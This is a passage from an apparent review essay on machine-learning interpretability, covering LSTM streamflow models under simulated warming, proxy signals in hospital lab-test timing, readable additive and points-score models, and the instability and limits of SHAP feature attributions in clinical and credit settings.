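Wi and Steinschneider then warmed the temperature record and recalculated PET with two formulas. One uses temperature and day length. The other also uses the energy that reaches the ground, and hydrologists generally consider it more realistic under warming. For the historical weather, the two formulas gave nearly the same PET. With 4 °C of warming, the temperature formula gave about 16% more. A model that really used PET to calculate evaporation should therefore predict less water loss under warming with the energy formula.

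The conventional models had a median loss of flow of 17% to 25% with the temperature formula and 6% to 9% with the energy formula. The LSTM lost about 20% with the energy formula and nearly the same with the temperature formula. Although PET was among its inputs and labelled as such, the LSTM evidently relied on temperature instead. Its training did not discourage this, because the two PET series had correlations of 0.94 and 0.83 with daily temperature.

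A variant of the LSTM in the same study is probably the clearest counterexample to the argument from readable inputs. It had the same inputs and training data, but its structure conserved water and kept evaporation from exceeding PET. Its losses were much smaller with the energy formula, and close to those of the conventional models with either formula. Two networks that both predicted past flow well therefore produced quite different forecasts for a warmer climate from the same list of inputs. A third network, which conserved water but didn't limit evaporation, was fairly insensitive to the choice of formula, so conserving water wasn't enough by itself.

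Wi and Steinschneider tested whether the Great Lakes LSTM's training data had lacked warm enough places. They used an LSTM that other researchers had trained on 531 basins across the United States, many of them much warmer. Its median loss was even larger, at 25%. To see why, they compared pairs of basins with almost the same rainfall. When one basin was 4 °C warmer than the other, it had about 20% less flow on average and about 20% more PET, but it also got about 9% more sunshine. Warming alone, with sunshine held fixed, would raise PET by only 9% to 14%. The network had apparently learned how warmer places differ from cooler ones and applied this to a place that gets warmer.

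Nobody has measured the flow of these rivers in a climate 4 °C warmer, so the benchmark here is other models. Those models don't always agree, for instance on whether low flows would rise or fall. It is therefore fair to call the LSTM's predicted losses implausible, but calling them wrong would go too far. However, the finding that the LSTM barely responded to the choice of PET series doesn't depend on the benchmark.

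Other LSTMs have made different errors. In an earlier study of 15 Californian watersheds, Wi and Steinschneider found that an LSTM often predicted more annual flow when temperatures rose and rain stayed the same. Li and colleagues tested a publicly released flood-forecasting LSTM and found that warming correctly lowered its predicted runoff, but by too little. In one run, runoff fell by 0.088 mm for each extra millimetre of evaporative demand, against 0.20 mm in a simple model that conserves water exactly. They ran the network on a hypothetical average catchment and had to fill in several of its inputs. Rain and temperature mean the same thing in all of these studies, but knowing what they mean wouldn't have helped anyone guess which network would predict more flow, which would predict too large a drop and which would hardly respond to warming.

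### Whether such tests are fair

A reasonable objection to changing one input and holding the others fixed is that weather variables tend to change together. A warmer day usually has more sunshine and higher PET, and a network trained without any warm days that lack them may produce odd outputs that it would never produce in practice.

Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025) accept this as a limit of their own experiment in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*. They trained an LSTM on Swiss catchments and fed it rainfall that engineers expect only once in 50, 100 or 300 years. To keep the rest of the weather realistic, they replaced the rain only on days when it was already extreme. As the storms grew, the model predicted less extra runoff for each added millimetre of rain, although a soaked catchment should shed more of the water.

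The objection doesn't apply to another of their findings. They calculated from the network's structure and parameters that it could never predict a flow above 73 mm a day, so no weather, realistic or not, would make it predict the 183 mm flood in its training data. Its median NSE in the test period was still 0.84, better than the 0.79 of a hybrid model whose runoff didn't level off in the same way.

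The objection is stronger for the temperature pulses. Li and colleagues say the same about their benchmark, where a violation of physics can't always be distinguished from an unfamiliar input. But it is a poor defence of the claim that experts understand the model. If a network behaves unpredictably on a warm, dry day because its training data contains few of them, an expert can know what "temperature" means and still not know what the network will do with it. And people want flood forecasts and climate projections precisely for unfamiliar weather.

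### Laboratory tests and the doctors who order them

In medicine, an input with a familiar name can reflect a doctor's judgement as well as the patient's biology. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, examined 272 common laboratory tests in the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals to find out how much of the records' predictive value came from the way hospitals work. The time a test was ordered predicted whether the patient survived, in some cases better than its result did.

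*Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, a review of what hospital records can reveal about daily rhythms, explains that staff usually draw blood early in the morning so that the results are ready for doctors' rounds three or four hours later. A test at another hour often means that somebody was worried, so its timing is informative even if the result is normal. The review also describes researchers who saw blood sugar rise and fall over 24 hours in critically ill patients and attributed this to the body clock. Later work found that at least part of the pattern arose because staff tested sicker patients more often.

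How often a patient has tests is also informative. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) compared the amount of data on each of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics with the anaesthetists' standard grade of how ill the patient was. Patients in grade 4 had laboratory results on five times as many days as those in grade 1, and medication orders on nearly seven times as many.

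A prediction model can learn from a doctor's worry without an input called "the doctor is worried". Suppose one of its inputs is creatinine, a measure of kidney function. If the model also receives the time of the test, or can tell that a value is missing, it has some information about why anyone measured creatinine. A cardiologist who checks the table of inputs will still see only familiar names.

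This kind of proxy is sometimes acceptable. The timing of a test does predict survival, and a hospital that only wants to know how many intensive care beds it will need next week may be happy to use it. But the model becomes unreliable if the hospital changes its routine. For example, if the hospital began running the same tests on everyone at midnight, the model would still treat a midnight test as a bad sign, even though the timing would no longer be related to the patient's condition. The model is also less useful to the doctor at the bedside, because its warning partly reflects the doctor's own suspicion.

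*Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a model that follows 39 laboratory values over time. The paper warns that doctors often order tests because they suspect something, and that patients with more severe disease have more tests. The researchers fill in missing values before making a prediction, but acknowledge that some information about the pattern of testing still gets through. They run control analyses to measure how much it contributes, which tells a reader far more than the names of the 39 values do.

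The credit score is a similar case in lending. The most important inputs in Yang and colleagues' loan model were credit scores from outside sources. Loan officers know what a credit score is for, but they can't tell from its name which facts about the borrower went into it or how much each one counted. If the outside source revised its formula, the loan model's decisions could change while its list of inputs stayed the same. This argument is based on where the variable comes from, so it is weaker evidence than a pulse test, which measures what a model does.

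### What familiar inputs are good for

The pulse and warming experiments were possible only because the inputs had meanings. A hydrologist can say what should happen to a river when the air warms and the rain stays the same, which nobody could do for a one-unit increase in an input called "component 17".

Li and colleagues turned this into a set of 37 tests, most of which any hydrologist could explain in a sentence. Rain can't change the flow before it falls. The same storm should produce more runoff on wet ground than on dry. Once the rain stops, the flow should decline until it rains again. They wrote down each question before building its test, then checked that every test passed models that obey the physics exactly and failed models with a deliberate defect. Of the 37 tests, 11 applied to the flood-forecasting LSTM, and it failed six of them. For example, after two years without rain,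 it still predicted a nearly constant flow of 0.3 mm a day. Models built from physical equations did about as well overall as the learned ones, passing 76% of the tests that applied to them against 74%, so such tests are useful beyond machine learning.

Experts should say what they expect before they see the result, because it is easy to think of a reason for almost any response afterwards. Simple made-up inputs help with this. In *Capabilities of Deep Learning Models on Learning Physical Relationships* (2021), researchers gave a trained LSTM a year of temperatures in a smooth wave, from about −7 °C to 22 °C, with no rain or snow. In a second experiment they added steady precipitation from mid-October to mid-March and looked at the flow in the melting season. These inputs are simple enough for a hydrologist to sketch the expected flow before seeing the model's output.

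Familiar inputs also let experts catch errors in the data. For the same month of weather, the flood-forecasting LSTM gave volumes of runoff that differed by 74% of the rain that fell, depending on whether the record was hourly or daily. Li and colleagues traced the gap to the units. The network has no input for the length of a time step, so it treated each hourly rate of rainfall as a whole day's rain. Someone who knows roughly how much rain falls in an hour can find a mistake like that, but if the inputs had been anonymous codes, it would just have looked like a bad prediction.

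Clinicians and lenders could write similar tests. A doctor might keep a patient's results fixed, move the time of the blood test from six to three in the morning, and see how far the predicted risk of death rises. A lender might raise only an applicant's income and check that the predicted risk of default doesn't go up. Neither test requires looking inside the model. Passing them wouldn't prove that the model is sound in other respects. Li and colleagues say that a model can pass all of their own tests and still predict a real river badly.

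## Models simple enough to read

A readable form lets people see how a model combines its inputs, which a list of the inputs alone doesn't. The usual examples are points scores, small decision trees and additive models.

### Working out a prediction by hand

A *points score* gives whole-number points for a few facts about a person and adds them up. Doctors have built hundreds of them. A score can be easy to follow and still be unfair. Rudin mentions one from 1928 for predicting parole violations that counted against anyone who was a recent immigrant or a "ne'er do well".

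A *decision tree* is a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question or the prediction. Rudin gives a small example, a list of three rules that an algorithm found in criminal records from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

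An *additive model* turns each input into a number and adds up the numbers:

g(E[y]) = b<sub>0</sub> + f<sub>1</sub>(x<sub>1</sub>) + ... + f<sub>p</sub>(x<sub>p</sub>)

E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no event such as death is its probability. b<sub>0</sub> is the starting value, and each f is a curve one can plot for a single input. The function g is needed to link probabilities to sums because a sum can be any number, while a probability must stay between 0 and 1. Medical and credit models mostly use the log odds, g(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). If every curve is a straight line, the model is a logistic regression. Explainable boosting machines let the curves bend and add some terms for pairs of inputs.

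Suppose a hospital uses three curves to estimate the risk of dying from pneumonia. The curves' values are invented for this example. The starting value is −2.2, the log odds of a 10% risk.

- Age: under 50, −0.3; 50 to 69, 0; 70 to 84, +0.2; 85 or over, +0.4.
- Temperature: up to 40 °C, 0; above 40 °C, +0.8.
- Diastolic blood pressure: 50 or higher, 0; below 50, +1.0.

An 86-year-old woman arrives with a temperature of 41 °C and a diastolic pressure of 45. Her total is −2.2 + 0.4 + 0.8 + 1.0 = 0. The formula 1 / (1 + e<sup>−total</sup>) converts this to a probability of 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%. With normal blood pressure, her total would have been −1.0 and her risk 27%.

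Readers can misread even this model. Low blood pressure raises the woman's risk by 23 percentage points, but it raises the risk of a 60-year-old with a normal temperature by only 13 points, from 10% to 23%. In both cases it multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. Anyone asking how much low blood pressure "adds" therefore needs to specify odds or probability.

Multiplying the three curves by ten turns them into a points score. The woman gets 4 + 8 + 10 = 22 points, and a nurse could look up the risk for 22 points on a printed card.

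### Rudin's case for readable models

A readable model is its own explanation, so Rudin's worry about unfaithful explanations doesn't apply. She also gives practical reasons for using such models in high-stakes decisions, and many of them draw on COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each person. If staff get each fact wrong 1% of the time, and the errors are independent, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. The list of three rules is about as accurate as COMPAS on the Florida data, and judges who read it could see at once that it leaves out the seriousness of the current crime too.

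Rudin calls it a myth that there is *necessarily* a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. People sometimes state her claim too broadly. She means mainly tables of data whose columns are meaningful, unlike the year of daily weather that goes into a streamflow LSTM. She bases the claim partly on her work predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. The team gained much more by reading the results, finding mistakes in the data and starting again.

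Her other reason is theoretical. She defines the *Rashomon set* as all the models whose accuracy on a data set comes close to the best. This set can be large, because many quite different models often fit a finite data set about equally well. A large and varied set probably includes at least one simple model. This makes accurate simple models likely, but doesn't prove that one exists for any particular problem. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a later survey by Rudin and others, still calls it "absolutely magical" that such models exist for so many data sets.

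Simple models can be hard to find. One method Rudin describes minimises the share of cases the model gets wrong plus λ times the model's size. With λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. One of her collaborators spent months trying to build a points score without such a method.

### Whether they cost accuracy

The best-known evidence from lending comes from a 2018 competition in which the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black-box model and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an additive model instead and won a prize. She reports that readable models did as well as the black boxes on these data, though as an entrant she was not a neutral observer.

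*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) compared five kinds of model on two hospital data sets. It scored each model by its AUC, the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who had the outcome than to a random patient who didn't.

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
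| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest (many trees) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (boosting) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive models with pairs did best in one comparison and effectively tied for best in the other. The simplest model did worse in both. An earlier study of a different set of pneumonia patients found a far bigger difference, with an AUC of 0.86 for a neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression. Caruana and colleagues also tested a common simplification, used in points scores, which replaces continuous inputs such as age with bands chosen by doctors. Their model's AUC fell by about 0.01.

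Broader comparisons partly support this. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, tested seven additive models against seven common alternatives on 20 data sets and found no strict trade-off. A systematic review, *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2026), found that neural networks tended to perform better on larger data sets and those with more inputs, but judged the difference modest for many tabular data sets. This is consistent with *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), which says complexity should help when the relationship is complicated and there is enough varied data to learn it from.

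The newest black boxes, *tabular foundation models*, are a more serious challenge. Developers train them in advance on many other tables, then give them the cases from a new table. *TabArena* (2025) introduced a continually updated benchmark for models of tabular data, and *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces its rankings from October 2026, covering 99 methods and 51 data sets. The ratings work like chess ratings, and a lead of 400 points means an expected win about 91% of the time, according to *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026).

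A tuned explainable boosting machine, which is readable, had a rating of 1,220 points, compared with 1,336 for tuned XGBoost and 1,957 for the leading foundation model. By the usual formula, XGBoost should beat the boosting machine on about two data sets in three, and the foundation model should beat it on nearly all of them. The ratings count wins but not their size. When errors were compared with those of the best method on each data set, the boosting machine trailed by an average of 21%, XGBoost by 18%, the foundation model by 4%, and a tuned linear model by 35%.

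Rudin's claim therefore holds up fairly well against the boosted trees used in most clinical and credit papers, but it looks much weaker against the best models of late 2026. These results are averages over many kinds of tables, so a hospital or bank can find out how much accuracy it would lose with a readable model only by fitting both kinds of model to its own data. It should also try several readable models, because Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 readable methods on 216 data sets and found no stable ranking for yes-or-no outcomes.

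A benchmark on fixed data also doesn't measure the benefit Rudin saw in New York, where reading the model led to better data. And a model can score better on a test set by relying on a pattern that would be dangerous in use.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large American project set out to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks. A less accurate model, made of if-then rules, included the surprising rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

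*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the researchers asked the doctors about this pattern at the next project meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals often sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home might have withheld the care that was keeping them alive. Testing the model on patients held out of training wouldn't have revealed the danger, because those with asthma had received intensive care too.

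The neural networks had almost certainly also learned that asthma lowered the risk. The team could have corrected this, but worried about similar patterns that nobody had found. They chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to 14,199 patients from that project. Its graphs again showed a lower risk for patients with asthma. They also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns the original team had missed. The graph for heart rate had a strange shape because the data contained no rates between 40 and 120. Whoever recorded the data had apparently entered every normal rate as zero.

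A researcher could have found the asthma pattern in a neural network by switching the asthma input on and off and comparing the predicted risks. But someone has to think of running that test on asthma, and then on every other input. An additive model has a separate graph for each input, so the pattern is visible even if nobody suspected a problem.

But the graph couldn't show the reason. The model's 46 inputs covered medical history, examinations, laboratory tests and X-rays, and none recorded whether a patient went to intensive care. If asthma protected people against pneumonia, the patient data and the graph could have looked the same. The doctors could suggest intensive care as the reason because they knew how hospitals treat asthma. It may not be the only reason. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner, and the graph can't show how much of the effect comes from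 each.

Reading the model doesn't reveal the right correction either. Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Estimating how much it should raise the risk would require data on pneumonia patients with asthma whom doctors had not treated aggressively, and nobody could ethically run that study. The original term also isn't wrong for every purpose. Caruana (2022) considers the unrepaired model a good one for health insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under the usual care.

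### Weights that depend on the other inputs

A term in a model can depend on which other inputs the model includes, as in Lipton's vaccination example, so it may not be a fact about its own input alone. Suppose a linear model lowers an applicant's default score by 2 for each extra $10,000 of income and raises it by 3 for each extra $10,000 of debt, and that applicants who earn $10,000 more owe $8,000 more on average. If the lender drops debt from the model and retrains it, the weight on income becomes −2 + 0.8 × 3 = +0.4.

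In the second model, higher income seems to make people riskier. Neither weight is wrong, because the first model compares applicants with the same debt and the second compares applicants regardless of debt. A loan officer who saw only the second model could easily draw the wrong conclusion about income.

Correlated inputs can also split an effect between them. In the readmission model of Caruana and colleagues, one high-risk patient's contributions for hospital stays in the last three months, six months, twelve months and ever were 0.21, 0.28, 0.30 and 0.31. Each is modest, but together they triple the odds of readmission. If the researchers had kept only one of these inputs, its curve would probably have been much steeper. They warn that an input's curve can change when someone adds or removes a correlated input.

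### Many accurate models, many stories

The statistician Leo Breiman called the problem that very different models can fit the same data about equally well the *Rashomon effect*, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Rudin named her Rashomon set after the same idea. The effect is awkward for her argument because, although one of many accurate models is probably simple, that model is only one of many accounts that fit the data.

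Lumadjeng and colleagues reduced a loan model from 42 inputs to seven. There are nearly 27 million possible sets of seven, and more than one of them probably predicts well. Two banks could therefore each publish a short, accurate rule and give their customers different accounts of which inputs matter.

The pneumonia data provide a milder example. In the additive model, the risk of death jumps at around age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the first jump, perhaps through changes in health insurance, and that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently. When they fitted an additive model with smoother curves, called splines, the risk simply rose with age. That model was somewhat less accurate, so the jumps may be real, but the researchers say they can't rule out chance or the influence of other variables. They propose refitting the model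 on other samples to see whether the jump at 86 persists. The same check would be useful for any claim based on the shape of a curve.

Rudin sees an advantage in having many accurate models, because experts can choose one that makes sense to them. That is reasonable if they want a model they can use and correct, but citing it as evidence for what they already believed is risky, since they chose it partly because it matched those beliefs.

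### Too many graphs to read

The pneumonia model has 56 terms, and a doctor could look at the graphs of all of them in an afternoon. The readmission model has 4,456 terms, which would take about 74 hours to read at one minute per graph.

Caruana and colleagues deal with this by showing only the terms that matter most for each patient. They display six terms for each of three patients and say that experts can fully "understand" the model's predictions. That seems doubtful for one of the patients, who had a 93% predicted chance of readmission, against an average of 9%. In log odds that is a rise of about 4.9, and the six terms account for only 1.5 of it. More than two thirds of the rise came from terms the reader doesn't see. The researchers say that fewer than 100 terms are often relevant to any one patient, but that is still far more than the handful of items that, as Rudin notes, people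 can keep in mind at once.

Individual terms can be hard to read too. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the plots for pairs of inputs are often too irregular to interpret or check against expert knowledge. He restricts each plot to a simple hill-like shape. On six data sets, the restricted models were about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as models with unrestricted pairs. If that holds more widely, much of the irregular detail adds little accuracy.

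The number of terms isn't enough to support a claim that a model is readable, and a paper should also report who read them. Whether people make better decisions with a short model is a separate question that needs experiments.

### Readable, but not disclosed

A model can also be easy to read and still be secret. Rudin notes that COMPAS, going by its documentation, would be interpretable if its owner published it. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, argue that keeping an interpretable model secret can be worthwhile. Lenders want to protect their models from competitors, who could copy one by submitting made-up applications and studying the answers. If accurate explanations make copying easier, lenders may prefer black boxes with unreliable explanations.

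Zhong and colleagues propose giving reasons that are true but narrower than the real rule. Suppose the model refuses everyone with an income below $5,000. The lender could tell a 19-year-old that it refused her because her income is below $5,000 *and* she is 20 or younger. They count this reason as completely faithful, because the model refuses everyone who meets both conditions. A competitor learns less from this reason than from the full rule.

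They tested the method on three credit data sets, letting a simulated competitor submit up to 2,000 applications. The method generally made copying harder than revealing the actual rules did, though the advantage was less clear on one data set. None of its explanations covered an applicant the model would have accepted, while explanations from LIME, the post hoc method, covered between 3% and 20% of such applicants.

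The 19-year-old could still reasonably but wrongly conclude that she will qualify when she turns 21. The method includes a notice that there may be other reasons for the refusal, but the notice wouldn't correct her mistake about this reason. An explanation can therefore meet a strict definition of faithfulness and still mislead the person who receives it.

The lender's analysts can read the whole model, so they can honestly call it interpretable. An applicant or journal reviewer who can't see the model has to take their word for it.

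## Feature attributions offered as interpretation

Many applied papers keep an opaque model and add feature attributions, usually with SHAP. What the attributions show depends on how the method calculates them.

### How SHAP divides up a prediction

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing money that a group has earned together. Each member receives the average of what their arrival would add, taken over every possible order in which the members could join. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied this rule to machine learning. The inputs are the members of the group, and the amount to divide is the gap between one prediction and the model's average prediction.

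The share of input *j* is

φ<sub>j</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here *p* is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out *j*. The term v(S) is the model's expected output when only the inputs in S are known. The second bracket is the change in that expected output when *j* also becomes known, and the first is the fraction of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before *j*.

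Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of shares has all three of the properties that *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) lists as local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy means the shares add up to the gap. Missingness means an absent input gets a share of zero. Consistency means an input's share can't fall if the model changes so that the input adds more.

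With 20 inputs, each share is a sum over more than 500,000 groups, so software uses faster methods. Kernel SHAP samples the groups and works with any model. Tree SHAP uses the structure of decision trees. To rank the inputs for a whole data set, papers usually average the absolute values of the shares over many cases.

### Two right answers for one prediction

A model needs a value for every input, so the software has to fill in the inputs outside S to calculate v(S). There is more than one reasonable way to do this.

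Suppose a model has two inputs, temperature x<sub>1</sub> and potential evapotranspiration (PET) x<sub>2</sub>, and outputs the temperature, f = x<sub>1</sub>. Both inputs are standard normal (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and their correlation is 0.9. On one hot day both equal 2, so the model predicts 2. Its average prediction is 0, which leaves 2 units to divide between the inputs.

A missing input can be filled in independently, with values from all days, or conditionally, with values from days whose known inputs are similar to this day's. On days when PET is 2, the average temperature is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

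| Known inputs | Expected output, filled in independently | Expected output, filled in conditionally |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature | 2 | 2 |
| PET | 0 | 1.8 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

With independent filling, temperature adds 2 whether it comes first or second, so its share is 2 and PET's is 0. With conditional filling, temperature adds 2 if it comes first but only 0.2 if second, an average of 1.1. PET adds 1.8 if it comes first and nothing if second, an average of 0.9.

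Both answers are correct. The independent shares show which inputs the model uses, while the conditional shares show which inputs carry information about its predictions. PET carries plenty of that information even though the model doesn't use it.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for independent filling. They point out that the theory behind the SHAP software is based on conditional filling, while parts of the software use independent filling as an approximation. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) reports other researchers' argument that independent filling can give incorrect explanations when inputs are highly correlated. For example, it can give a model a hot day with midwinter PET. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that the choice should depend on the application.

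*Causal Shapley Values* proposes a third method, which credits an input with its effects on other inputs. In the example, the shares would be 1.1 and 0.9 if PET caused temperature, and 2 and 0 if temperature caused PET or the season caused both.

The example resembles Wi and Steinschneider's LSTM for the Great Lakes, which relied on temperature and made little use of PET. Because temperature and PET were closely correlated, conditional shares could still have attributed a large part of each prediction to PET, and a hydrologist might have taken that as a sign that the network handled evaporation properly.

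### A share doesn't predict the effect of a change

A loan officer may see that credit utilisation, the fraction of a borrower's credit limit in use, has a share of +8 percentage points in an applicant's predicted risk. This doesn't imply that lower utilisation would reduce the risk. Suppose utilisation is the model's only input, the applicant's predicted risk is 20% and the average is 12%. The shares have to add up to the 8-point difference, so utilisation gets all 8 points whether the predicted risk rises, falls or stays flat as utilisation increases around the applicant's current level.

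*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a much more general result. It covers methods whose shares add up to the gap and which, for additive models, give each input a share that depends only on that input's own curve. SHAP is one such method. Another is Integrated Gradients, which adds up a neural network's slope along a path from a reference case to the case in question.

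Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a rule using only the attribution cannot be guaranteed to do better than chance at telling whether a model's output rises or falls as a feature increases. The accuracy it can guarantee for rising models and the accuracy it can guarantee for falling models add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves. The proof takes two models that behave in opposite ways near the case being explained and adjusts them elsewhere until their attributions are identical.

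The theorem applies only to types of model flexible enough to include such pairs, which covers neural networks but not linear models. It also concerns guarantees across all possible models, so its conclusion might not apply to the networks people train in practice.

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets, five of tables and three of images. They took 20 test cases, moved one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the model's output changed. Then they checked whether they could have used the attributions to predict the direction of the change, or whether the model was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in nearly every test. Methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case, such as its slope, sometimes did much better on the tables.

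These tests didn't include boosted trees, the usual models in clinical papers. The theorem as stated doesn't cover them either, because its proof uses sloping lines and trees predict in steps. But the utilisation example works just as well with steps.

Researchers do draw the kind of conclusion that the theorem shows to be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which Shapley values near zero were taken to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's survival result. Bilodeau's group recommends changing the input and rerunning the model instead, much as hydrologists do with pulses of rain. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the models that respond to a ten-pixel watermark, with no false alarms, provided the model's output can't change too abruptly.

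### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One described a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal under one method and against it under another.

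The researchers then compared six attribution methods, including SHAP, LIME and four based on gradients. For a neural network that used seven inputs about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for at least some defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on German Credit, a data set of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 inputs each.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defends the methods by arguing that they often calculate different quantities, so nobody should expect them to agree. Disagreement is evidence of a fault only if both methods explain the same output, use the same reference data, and fill in inputs the same way. Krishna's results partly support this. The plain slope agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages slopes over slightly altered copies of a case, and disagreed with the slope multiplied by the input's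 value, which is a different quantity.

This is a good defence of the methods, but if each one answers a different question, a paper has to state its question before readers can interpret the ranking. Practitioners don't seem to choose methods by the question they want answered. When Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, in 86% of the answers people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or admitted they didn't know how to decide.

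*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) takes a more modest view of explanations, treating them as signals to use alongside other ways of debugging and validating a model. It also proposes training models so that explanation methods disagree less, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

### When the same method gives a new ranking

SHAP values also depend on the reference data, the past cases that supply the filled-in values. An applicant's income may count heavily against her when the reference group is all applicants, but hardly at all when the group is other people in her line of work.

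Even two samples of reference cases from the same group can give different results. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) ran SHAP five times on a neural network's predictions for the GMSC credit data set. With randomly sampled reference cases, the leading input for the same borrower differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons. A better sampling method cut this to 32.0%. The share attributed to each input barely changed, but some shares were so close that a small change altered their order.

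Retraining the model can change the ranking of inputs much more than changing the reference cases does. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) compares the two effects on breast cancer data with 30 inputs, which form 435 pairs. It calls a pair unstable if the order of its two inputs changed in more than 10% of comparisons. In 20 SHAP runs on one neural network, 11% of pairs were unstable with 50 reference cases and 4% with 200. Across 20 retrained networks, 87% were unstable. The rankings average over many patients, which probably explains why changing the reference cases mattered less than it did for individual borrowers.

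The paper also surveyed 77 public data sets, training 20 boosted-tree models on each with different random seeds. In 52 of the data sets (68%), at least one pair of correlated inputs swapped places in the importance ranking in more than 10% of the models. The paper's summary overstates this result by presenting it as the rate at which the "most important feature" changes. The survey counted any correlated pair, including pairs near the bottom of the ranking, and a data set with many inputs can have many pairs that might swap.

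The theorem in the title is that if two equally good models rank a pair of inputs in opposite orders, no ranking can match each model, stay the same for both and still place one input above the other. The problem arises when inputs are both correlated and about equally important. In 32,581 Lending Club loans, three pairs of inputs were clearly correlated, but none had an unstable ranking because one input in each pair mattered much more than the other.

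Credit data often contain strongly correlated inputs. In a data set on credit card defaults in Taiwan, each customer has six monthly bills, and the correlation between some months' bills is as high as 0.95. Caraker and colleagues averaged the SHAP values of 25 models to get a steadier ranking, but one pair of neighbouring months still swapped places 16% of the time. They also trained 25 models in a simulation with five kinds of income, such as salary and bonus. For 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the top reason for refusal depended on which model was used.

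Changing the type of model has a similar effect. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) made 93,510 comparisons across 24 data sets, using only models that made the same yes-or-no prediction. In 35.4% of them, the two SHAP rankings had a correlation below 0.5. Pairs such as boosted trees and a linear model disagreed much more than two models of the same type. The models may have given quite different probabilities, which makes the result a little less surprising. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) found that the top-five lists of different types of model had an average overlap of 0.44, roughly the score for two lists that share three of their five inputs, even though the models' accuracies differed by less than four percentage points.

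Caraker and colleagues stress that SHAP correctly calculates the shares for each model. A bank that wants to know about the one model it uses can reasonably ignore what a retrained model would have shown. But a medical paper that reports the "key predictors" of a disease makes a claim about patients, and a ranking that changes with the random seed is poor evidence for that claim.

Averaging over many models helps with claims about patients, but the result no longer describes any single model. Another option is to report correlated inputs as a group without ranking them.

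Researchers can also measure the instability. Zhang, Xu and Smith (2026), in *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, suggest repeating SHAP on 1,000 resamples of the data and rejecting models whose leading inputs change rank substantially. In their example, a model of *E. coli* infection in intensive care, SHAP ranked gender, age, sepsis, sedative use and potassium highest. Even a stable ranking wouldn't show that sedatives cause infections, since doctors may give more of them to sicker patients. Zhang and colleagues say causal questions need separate methods.

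### Which inputs seem to matter for UK floods

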